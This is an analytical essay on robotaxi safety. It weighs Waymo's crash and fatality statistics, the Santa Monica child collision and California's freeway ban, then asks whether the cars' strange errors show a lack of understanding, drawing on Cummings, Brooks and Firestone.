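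The results for individual cities agree less well. Waymo's injury figures show a larger reduction in San Francisco (90%) than in Phoenix (71%), but the IIHS study found a much smaller reduction in reportable crashes in San Francisco (35%) than in Phoenix (76%). The studies cover different years and kinds of crash. Waymo also adjusts for the dense districts where its cars drive, while IIHS compared the cars with human drivers across the wider urban area. The evidence that the cars crash much less is therefore stronger than the evidence for the size of the reduction in any one city.

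Both studies rely on Waymo for the mileage and the crash reports. Federal rules require the crash reports but not the mileage, which other companies don't publish in full. The results also can't be extended to other robotaxis. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, an early comparison in San Francisco, Chen and Shladover (2024) found that Waymo's cars crashed less often per mile than human drivers, while Cruise's crashed considerably more often.

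Another possible objection is that many robotaxis are empty, so nobody inside can be hurt. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. In a sample of more severe crashes, someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human-driven ones. When Jang counted only robotaxis with passengers, the driverless figure rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap in injury rates.

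This affects how often a crash injures someone, but not how often the cars crash. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%. That is a good reply, although empty cars do prevent some injuries, since a taxi would have had a driver inside who could be hurt.

Fault is harder to establish. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes from several months up to mid-2025. It judged that the one most clearly Waymo's fault happened when a wheel came off, which was not a software error. But outside reviewers depend heavily on the operators' own descriptions. Jang had a language model read such descriptions, and it identified only seven of the 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact suggested that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle.

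### What the record shows about deaths

Deaths on the road are rare enough that even 271 million miles is a short distance for measuring them. If cars kill people at a rate *r* per mile, the chance of no deaths in *M* miles is

P(no deaths) = *e*^(−*rM*)

This falls to 5% when *rM* is about 3. A fleet would therefore need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, which is close to the American average for 2024.

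Waymo has driven further than that, but people have died in crashes involving its cars. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the federal reports they studied, which ended in December 2024. In January 2025, a speeding car hit vehicles waiting at a junction in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo and died after another vehicle hit him. Neither account includes evidence of an error by the Waymo, but a fatal crash rate that ignores fault has to include both.

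Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes. Its category for serious injury or death contains three crashes, so at most three were fatal, unless Waymo is still waiting for a police report on another fatal crash. The table gives the highest death rate compatible with each possible count, assuming one death per fatal crash.

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Upper limit per 100 million miles (95% confidence) | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.2 |
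|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 250 million |
| 1 | 1.7 | 395 million |
| 2 | 2.3 | 525 million |
| 3 | 2.9 | 646 million |

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that the American rate has been between 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. At that rate, there would be three or four deaths over the distance Waymo's cars have driven. Two or three fatal crashes are too close to that number to show whether the cars are better or worse than average.

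The national rate isn't a very good benchmark. It includes rural roads and freeways, and it counts deaths, while Waymo's figures count the company's vehicles in crashes. Waymo says it hasn't yet driven enough miles to test fatal crashes separately.

Serious injuries give indirect evidence about deaths. A fleet with three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58 probably prevents some deaths too, because the same speeding and inattention that injure people also kill them. Waymo also simulated real fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations include only crashes that human drivers have had, so they can't measure deaths from errors that people would not make.

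### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. Teoh and colleagues say the child was nine and had minor injuries.

Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 miles an hour to under six before it hit the child. According to Waymo's model, an attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14. If so, the car probably prevented a worse injury, because a car at six miles an hour has less than a fifth of the energy it has at 14.

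NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been careful enough before the child appeared, given the school, the time of day, a crossing guard and other children nearby. The NTSB opened its own investigation. Waymo's comparison doesn't show whether the car had been careful enough, because it takes the car's approach speed as given.

The car might have stopped before reaching the child if it had been going only a mile or two an hour slower. Braking over a given distance takes the same amount off the *square* of a car's speed, however fast it was going. This car slowed from 17 miles an hour to about 6, so its squared speed fell by 17² − 6² = 253. A car that began braking at the same point at just under 16 miles an hour (√253 ≈ 15.9) would have stopped in time. Waymo's speeds are approximate, so the 16 mph figure is a rough estimate.

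Koopman made a similar criticism of the investigation into the Cruise dragging, where the robotaxi had sped up while a pedestrian was still crossing its lane. In both cases the software may have reacted faster than a person could, but failed to slow down for a danger that a person might have expected. A driver who sees parents dropping off children can slow down before seeing a child in the road. Many human drivers don't, and we don't know how many did on that street that morning.

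This collision is presumably one of the seven in Waymo's statistics that injured a pedestrian, compared with about 93 expected from human drivers. Those figures are good evidence that the cars protect pedestrians overall, but they don't show whether this car approached the school sensibly.

### What crash rates leave out

A crash rate counts only crashes, and the definition of a crash excludes many strange failures. Teoh and colleagues removed incidents on private property and those they didn't consider crashes, such as a parking gate's arm hitting a car. This makes sense when comparing driverless cars with human drivers, since people rarely report such incidents to the police. But it also removes much of the evidence about how driverless cars handle gates and car parks.

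The data that Waymo has to report also rarely include delays to ambulances and the like. The Waymo at the Austin shooting blocked an ambulance for about two minutes, according to a Verge article copied on thevergetoday.pages.dev (2026).

Near misses with road workers are also absent. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data don't include vehicles that weren't hit. If a robotaxi stopped suddenly and two other cars hit each other trying to avoid it, Waymo wouldn't count the crash.

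Waymo also takes its cars off the road in some of the hardest conditions, while human drivers keep driving. This probably has little effect on the headline reduction. Suppose that 2% of human driving and 5% of human injury crashes happen in storms that would keep Waymo's cars parked. Without those storms, the human rate would be about 3% lower, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 82% to about 81.5%. The missing storms matter more for predicting what the cars would do in a flood.

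Finally, a crash rate averages over many versions of the software. A faulty update can put the same new error into thousands of cars, as happened before the school bus recall, and the old average is weak evidence of how safe the new version is. Waymo's cars have had about one serious crash per 90 million miles. At four million miles a week, that is one every 23 weeks. If an update made such crashes ten times as common, we would expect only one every two or three weeks, so it could take a month or more to notice the change from serious injuries alone.

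### Four ways to judge the freeway ban

California's freeway ban followed incidents in which nobody was hurt, which makes it a useful test of how to weigh these two kinds of evidence. Potter reports that Waymo called them "largely isolated incidents", while the DMV described "recurrent incursions". People who agree about what happened can still disagree about the ban if they differ on how much risk is acceptable.

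**Expected harm.** One approach is to compare the injuries and deaths we would expect with and without the cars, and choose the option with the lower total. By this standard the case for robotaxis on city streets is very strong. Waymo says its cars have prevented injuries to at least 841 people, although this assumes that human drivers would otherwise have driven the same miles. Some passengers would have taken a bus, which Koopman and Widen note is far safer than a human-driven car. Robotaxis also drive extra miles between passengers, but this would cancel the benefit only if each trip took more than five times as many miles as the human-driven trip it replaced.

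We can't tell from this whether the ban reduces harm, because Waymo's figures exclude freeways. We would need to know how often the cars injure people there and how passengers travel instead. People who drive themselves on the freeway may crash more often than the robotaxis would have, and robotaxis that take city streets will meet more pedestrians and cyclists.

The absence of injuries is also weaker evidence than it seems, because even if each intrusion had a 24% chance of injuring somebody, 11 in a row would injure nobody about 5% of the time. The real chance per intrusion is probably much lower, but if it were 5%, an intrusion would injure somebody about every 36 weeks at the recent rate of 0.55 intrusions a week.

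Koopman and Widen define acceptable safety as meeting a set of constraints, of which reducing overall risk is only one. In one of their hypothetical examples, a new system halves total road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. Many people would object to such a system.

This approach supports the ban fairly directly. Staying out of a closed lane is a reasonable constraint, and Waymo's cars kept breaking it after a repair. The regulator can act before a car hits a worker, just as the police can stop a drunk driver before a crash. NHTSA's recalls work similarly. According to Koopman and Widen, the agency looks for particular defects and has not historically excused a defect because the vehicle reduces risk overall.

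It is hard to decide how strict the constraints should be. If regulators demanded that no robotaxi ever enter a closed lane, they could keep a fleet off the road that would have prevented many injuries. Waymo cites a RAND study whose models suggest that deploying cars slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting for much better ones. This is a good argument against requiring perfection everywhere, but California's ban still lets Waymo operate on the city streets where it built its safety record.

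We might also object to a system that makes most people safer by putting a few others in more danger. Waymo's published figures largely address this worry on city streets, since injuries to pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists have all fallen by more than 80%. But the figures have no category for road workers or firefighters.

A worker behind a row of cones relies on drivers to treat the lane as closed. If robotaxis are more likely than people to drive into it, she faces an extra risk at work, while the passengers get the convenience of a freeway trip. She may still be safer over the whole week if the same cars make her walk home less dangerous. But she hasn't agreed to that exchange, and Waymo could probably remove most of the extra risk without giving up the benefit. So a fairness standard supports the ban if the cars enter work zones more often than human drivers do, but nobody has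 published the rate for human drivers.

Strange failures can also cluster in particular places. Koopman and Widen report that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents recorded by San Francisco's Fire Department were around the Tenderloin, a small and poor district. They add that the district has some of the most emergency calls in the country, so the cars may not have behaved worse there than elsewhere. But delayed fire engines are still a larger burden on people who need them more often.

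Surveys suggest that most people want driverless cars to be much safer than human drivers. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 people in China whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. They found that driverless cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerable. About half of the respondents hoped for a risk one hundredth of today's.

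An 82% reduction in injury crashes makes Waymo's cars about 5.6 times as safe by that measure, which would meet the lower standard. The 68% reduction in the IIHS study makes them about three times as safe, which would fall short of it. Neither result is close to a hundred times as safe. But respondents were judging the overall risk of traffic, so their answers apply only roughly to particular kinds of crash.

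There are also reasons not to treat survey answers as a safety standard. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) found that people demand more of driverless cars partly because they consider themselves better-than-average drivers. Jonathan Adkins, head of an association of state highway safety officials, complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that we expect these cars to be "flawless" while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. According to Smart Cities Dive, he wants people to judge the cars by data from millions of miles rather than by a "single viral video".

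His advice works well for the question of whether the cars are safer on city streets, but less well for the freeway ban. The data he refers to contain no freeway miles, and the DMV was responding to a repeated failure as well as a viral video. The surveys don't settle the matter either, because they included no question about whether a car with a low crash rate should be allowed to keep driving into work zones.

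### Is it safer, and does it understand?

Waymo also argues that its cars' crash rates would not be so much lower than human drivers' if the cars could not handle many of the challenging situations people face. This is right about common challenges, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, because the fleet meets them so often that failing at them would soon cause many injuries.

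The argument doesn't work for rare situations, because they have too little effect on the rate. Suppose the cars misunderstand ten scenes in every million miles, and one in 1,000 of those misunderstandings causes an injury crash. Those crashes would account for 0.01 of the total of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. If engineers eliminated these misunderstandings, the total would fall to 0.66, and nobody could detect the difference in the published figures.

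A driver can also understand what is happening on the road and still be dangerous. A 17-year-old who has just passed her test knows why workers close a lane and what a fire hose is for, but she is much more likely to crash than the average driver.

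## Does a strange error show a lack of understanding?

A new driver can understand the road and still crash often, while a robotaxi could crash rarely but understand little. Some researchers think a robotaxi's strange errors reveal this lack of understanding. Others think the errors show only that driving is hard to engineer.

### Three versions of the inference

In *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum, July 2023), Missy Cummings, an engineer and former senior safety adviser to NHTSA, argues that driving software and chatbots both work by guessing the next steering input or the next word from patterns in earlier examples. Neither can "understand" a situation, or the unobserved factors that a person would consider. No set of examples covers everything, so the software fails in unpredictable ways when conditions differ from its training. She concludes that it lacks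 "judgment in the face of uncertainty".

In her clearest example, from June 2022, a Cruise robotaxi began a left turn on a workable path, then braked hard and stopped in the middle of the junction. Its software had predicted that an oncoming Prius would turn, which was physically impossible at the speed the Prius was going. The Prius went straight and hit the robotaxi, injuring passengers in both cars.

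A driver knows from experience that a fast car can't take a tight corner. The physics is simple:

highest cornering speed = √(sideways grip × radius of the corner)

If the tyres can provide 8 metres per second squared of sideways acceleration and the corner has a radius of 10 metres, the fastest a vehicle can take it is about 9 metres a second, or 20 miles an hour. These are typical values, not figures from the crash. Engineers could build this formula into the prediction software. The crash therefore suggests that the software lacked a useful piece of naive physics or gave it too little weight, but it doesn't show that statistical software can't have it.

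Cummings argues both that software that works by statistical guessing can't understand anything and that its strange errors show this lack of understanding. If the first claim is right, even a robotaxi that never made a mistake would understand nothing, so the errors aren't needed as evidence. If such software might understand some things, the errors are her only evidence. She also lists the same crash as an example of human error in coding, which is a more ordinary explanation.

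Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of machine learning, writes in *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes* that unusual circumstances often confound machine learning, and that complicated domains contain more of them. He concludes that researchers should look for new ways to handle these "edge cases". Koopman made a similar argument about the long tail, but he was asking how safe the cars could become, while Marcus doubts that this kind of software is right for the job.

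In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, his annual review of his own forecasts, the roboticist Rodney Brooks describes an incident outside his house on a steep San Francisco street in November 2025. A FedEx lorry stood facing uphill while its driver unloaded a pallet, and the nine-foot load stuck out past the lorry's side. An empty Waymo came down the hill and tried to squeeze past. Brooks walked towards it until it backed away. It tried again within a minute, and then a third time. Eventually it turned round, which Brooks attributes to remote staff.

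Brooks thinks any human driver would have realised that the lorry was never going to reverse down the hill, and would have turned round. But he thinks Waymo has a chance of succeeding, and he took two dozen rides in its cars in 2025.

Cummings and Brooks both wrote before the floods and freeway closures of 2026, but people have drawn the same kind of inference from those.

### From one error to a missing ability

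Written out, the inference has four steps:

1. The car made a certain error.
2. A driver who understood the situation would almost never have made it.
3. No other explanation fits the error as well, so the car probably didn't understand the situation.
4. A car that didn't understand this situation probably doesn't understand many others.

The second and third steps come down to comparing two probabilities:

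odds after the error = odds before × (chance of the error without understanding / chance of the error with it)

In this example with invented numbers, a driverless car drives into deep water on a flooded road. Before the error, we give even odds that its software lacks any representation of what deep water does to a car. A car without that knowledge would drive into 80% of deep pools, while a car with it would still drive into 2% because sensors sometimes fail. The error therefore raises the odds that the knowledge is missing to 40 to 1, or a 98% probability. But if heavy rain was blinding the sensors, even a car with the knowledge might have driven in 60% of the time. The odds would then be only 4 to 3, or 57%.

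The same video can therefore be strong evidence or almost none, depending on what else might have gone wrong. Tandon and colleagues assign their incidents to failures of perception, planning or control, and conclude that existing fallback systems "lack understanding of human cues". But they work from public accounts rather than logs, so they have little information about other possible causes.

One case is a driverless car that San Francisco police pulled over in 2022 for driving at night without headlights. When the officer walked away, the car moved forward briefly and stopped again with its hazard lights on. It may have failed to recognise a police stop, or it may have been moving to a safer place to wait, as a person might.

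### The argument from success

People who resist the inference can use the same reasoning to argue from good performance to understanding, as Waymo does when it cites its low crash rate. Software with no working grasp of how people and vehicles behave would be very unlikely to drive 271 million miles and injure so few people. The best explanation of the record is that the software has such a grasp, at least of common situations.

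Srikanth Thirumalai, who is in charge of Waymo's onboard software, said that deploying driverless cars safely at scale takes more than better AI, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). If he is right, a strange error may mean only that some of the other work is unfinished. Some of Waymo's critics also treat the errors as bad engineering. Sullivan (2026), in *As AI enteres the real world*, calls the cars' trouble with closed freeways a "ridiculous engineering failure", because highway construction is common.

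Brooks's answer to the argument from success is that when a person does one sophisticated thing well, we can assume she can do many others, but we can't assume this about a machine, according to Inframethodology's *Performance and Competence*. Someone who can drive across San Francisco almost certainly knows what wet concrete is, because she learned both by living in the world. Software trained to drive may be able to cross the city without knowing what wet concrete is.

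Good demonstrations have misled experts before. Strange Cosmos' *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem* quotes a former Tesla engineer who had a perfect ride in a Waymo around Palo Alto in about 2014 and thought the technology was very close, but it still took a long time. If that ride was ten miles long, a car that failed every 3.3 miles on average would have had a 5% chance of completing it without a fault. Raffi Krikorian, former head of Uber's self-driving division, wrote of "the brittleness hiding behind smooth performance" in a passage reproduced on DSHR's Blog (2026).

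But Brooks's point also weakens the inference from strange errors. If a machine can have one ability without related ones, it may also lack one ability without lacking the others. We would doubt the general judgement of a sober person who deliberately drove into a flooded creek. When a robotaxi does the same, we learn something about how it handles water, but perhaps very little about how it handles fire hoses. The fourth step of the inference therefore needs separate evidence.

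### What a car knows and what it does

The psychologist Chaz Firestone objects to the third step. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), he applies cognitive scientists' distinction between what a system knows (competence) and what it does (performance). Someone who says "I swimmed yesterday" usually knows the past tense of "swim" and has made a slip. Firestone, who writes mainly about image recognition, argues that strange machine errors can also come from limits that have little to do with what the machine knows.

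His examples show how to test whether an error comes from a lack of understanding. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But when researchers showed them puppet shows, they stared longer at an object that floated without support than at one resting on a surface. Apparently babies know that things fall, and drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands.

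Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to talk, but that might be because of their vocal tracts. To remove that obstacle, researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee they called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, so he probably lacked the ability to learn it.

Suppose mud covers a robotaxi's cameras and lidar, and it drives into a flood. If engineers clean the sensors, repeat the scene and the car stops, it already had the relevant competence. If it drives in again, the mud wasn't the whole explanation. Blocked sensors can't explain the San Antonio flood failure, because according to Waymo's report the car had detected the water. A separate question is whether the muddy car detected that its view was blocked. Human drivers notice when they can't see through the windscreen, and they slow down.

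A system may also make a strange error because its possible responses are limited. Firestone and a colleague showed people meaningless patterns that an image network had labelled as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. People wouldn't normally call the pattern a crossword, but when they had to choose from a few of the network's labels, they chose the same label as the network more often than chance would predict. A robotaxi that stops in a bad place may likewise be choosing the least bad option from a short list.

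Remote assistance is a rough version of this experiment, because the person sees only the car's images and answers a narrow question. In Austin, a person doing this work gave the wrong answer about a school bus. One mistake is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to blame every such error on the software's lack of understanding.

Firestone avoids the obvious danger of using the distinction to excuse every failure. He describes an experiment in which nine image networks had to judge whether two simple shapes were the same, and all nine did little or no better than chance. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network hadn't clearly beaten chance after a million. The shapes were easy to see and there were only two possible answers, so Firestone concludes that those networks really lacked something people have.

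The distinction also matters less if common sense is defined broadly, to include using one's knowledge at the right moment. Mud on the lidar is still a good excuse for an error, because it keeps the evidence from reaching the software, but a badly set priority is a weaker excuse.

### How human errors would look to a machine

If machines had always done the driving and people were now applying to take over, the examiners would learn that some applicants drive after taking a drug that slows their reactions and that others read messages at 60 miles an hour. These errors would seem strange to the examiners because driverless cars won't drive drunk or high, as Zipper (2026) notes in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*. The examiners might conclude that humans don't understand what a collision is.

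The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls it "anthropofabulation" when people score animals or machines against an inflated idea of human competence. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, he complains that critics examine the machine's performance closely but rarely ask how they chose and scored the human equivalent. A column in The Dallas Express, *Waymo's Robotaxi Problem Is Getting Harder to Ignore*, is a good example. It contrasts Waymo's cars with humans, who have supposedly understood for generations that you stop for a school bus, even though the bus drivers' survey found that tens of thousands of drivers a day don't stop.

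However, people who drive badly because of drink or phones drive competently again without them. A robotaxi is never drunk or bored, so when it makes an error with clean sensors and plenty of time, there are fewer possible explanations besides a lack of understanding.

The objection does show that strangeness is a poor measure of how much an error reveals. In October 2025 a Waymo in San Francisco ran over KitKat, a shop cat that had wandered under the car (*Waymos are convenient, safe and increasingly obnoxious*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). The error looks ordinary because human drivers can do this without knowing that a cat was there. But if the car's sensors tracked the cat as it went underneath, the software then failed to represent that the hidden cat was still there. A car that won't move with a cone on its bonnet looks absurd, but the error reveals little about what the car understands.

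### Filmed failures and unfilmed successes

Herger (2026), in *Waymo's Uuupsis and Spin*, mentions about four million driverless trips a month alongside a few viral clips. Waymo's own figure is lower, at half a million trips a week, or a little over two million a month, but that still includes a very large number of trips that nobody had a reason to film. The Los Angeles Times columnist writes that when Waymos are in the news, "it's almost never good".

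If a fleet makes 26 million trips a year and does something inexplicable on one in a million of them, that is enough strange errors for a new video clip every fortnight. People who know the cars only from these clips will greatly overestimate how often the cars fail. Human taxi drivers would probably supply at least as many clips if people filmed them as eagerly.

A single example isn't enough to show that the cars don't understand the road, because people who understand the road also have lapses. An example is stronger evidence when a random lapse doesn't explain it well. Brooks's Waymo, for instance, tried to pass the lorry three times, so its error wasn't a momentary slip.

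The same goes for the seven Waymos that drove between the cones of closed freeway lanes on one day in May 2026. The count comes from Waymo's recall filing, so it doesn't depend on which clips went viral. If 100 Waymos had passed such closures that day, and each had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of making this error, the probability of seven or more errors would be less than one in ten billion. The errors almost certainly had a common cause, but that cause could have been a fault in perception.

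Journalists sometimes describe a failure in words that assume its cause. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars that keep encountering situations "they have no script to handle". But a car may have a suitable script and apply the wrong one, as Cruise's did when it dragged the pedestrian.

### Understanding some things and not others

Understanding may come in degrees and vary by subject. A Cruise car's software assumed that the hidden front of a bus still existed, and a Waymo stopped when a police officer raised a hand. Either car might still have lacked a useful representation of wet concrete.

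A single incident can also combine good judgement with bad. According to The Dallas Express, the Waymo that blocked an ambulance near the Austin shooting had got stuck while attempting a U-turn. A sensible driver might turn round on seeing an emergency ahead. The car may have recognised that it should leave and then failed at the manoeuvre, or it may have been turning for an unrelated reason.

Someone who thinks the cars lack common sense can accept all this. They can argue that if engineers have to prepare a car separately for water, smoke and hoses, it lacks the part of common sense that carries over to new situations. But people's common sense has limits too. Someone who drives well in Phoenix may drive badly on ice, even though she knows it is slippery. It is more useful to ask how far a car's knowledge carries over, which engineers can measure.

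### Tests that could tell the explanations apart

Engineers could rebuild Brooks's street in a simulator and change one detail at a time. Some changes, such as the lorry's colour or the time of day, shouldn't affect what the car does. But Cummings writes in IEEE Spectrum that the time of day alone can change how such a car drives along a given road, possibly because the sun is at a different angle.

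Other changes should affect the car's decision. It makes sense to wait for a minute if the lorry's driver has closed the back and is climbing into the cab, but it makes more sense to turn round if he has just started to unload a pallet. The test should include both kinds of change, because a car that always turned round would look consistent across 100 colours of lorry, even though it would be wrong whenever it should have waited.

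Repairs provide another test. If engineers set aside some related scenes that a repair doesn't target, they can calculate how much of the improvement carried over:

transfer = fall in failures on the scenes set aside / fall in failures on the scenes targeted

Suppose a car enters 20 of 100 lanes closed with cones, and 20 of 100 closed in other ways, such as with tape or a parked police car. After a repair, it enters only two of the lanes with cones. If it still enters 19 of the other lanes, the transfer is 1/18, or about 6%, and the engineers have mostly taught it about cones. If it enters six of the other lanes, the transfer is 14/18, or about 78%, which suggests that it now represents something closer to the general concept of a closed lane.

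The traffic break on Interstate 280 was a real case of this sort, because several months after Waymo had fixed how its cars handled construction zones, patrol cars held back traffic without using cones. The car failed, but one case isn't enough to calculate a percentage.

Engineers can also test for understanding by removing the usual cue while keeping the reason behind it. San Francisco's power cut did this when it turned off many traffic lights. The Waymos already had a rule for dark lights, which was to treat the junction as a four-way stop. Waymo says they got through such junctions thousands of times that day, although it seemed to Brooks that the cars were waiting for green lights that never came. The power cut therefore mostly tested that rule and the supply of remote staff.

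A situation with a misleading cue is a better test of understanding. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that entered a junction on a green light and collided with a fire engine that was crossing on red with its siren and lights on. A driver who understands what a green light is for knows that it doesn't guarantee an empty junction. Firestone would want engineers to check that nothing had hidden the fire engine from the sensors before concluding that the car lacked this understanding.

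The 2026 simulator experiment by Kimbrell and colleagues, in which written rules inferred a red light from the movement of other cars, was roughly of this kind. The rules helped a lot, but Firestone would probably not consider the comparison with the network alone fair. The network judged the light from the front camera's image, while the rules could also use what groups of nearby vehicles had done within a 20-second window. A person who saw only one photograph of the junction might have missed the light too. To find out whether the network was unable to reason from traffic or just lacked the information to do so, the researchers would have to train and test a network on the same 20 seconds.

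The rules also need to be tested on other situations, since the researchers wrote them for traffic lights and blocked lanes. Kimbrell and colleagues point out that a person who sees several cars ahead drive past what looks like a stop sign will suspect that she has misread it. If the existing rules handled this case unchanged, that would be evidence that they capture something general about how drivers behave, whereas needing a new rule would be evidence against it.

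If engineers know a scene is in the test, they can train the car for it, and a pass then shows only that the training worked. An outside body would therefore have to keep inventing new scenes and publish each one only after the cars had driven through it.
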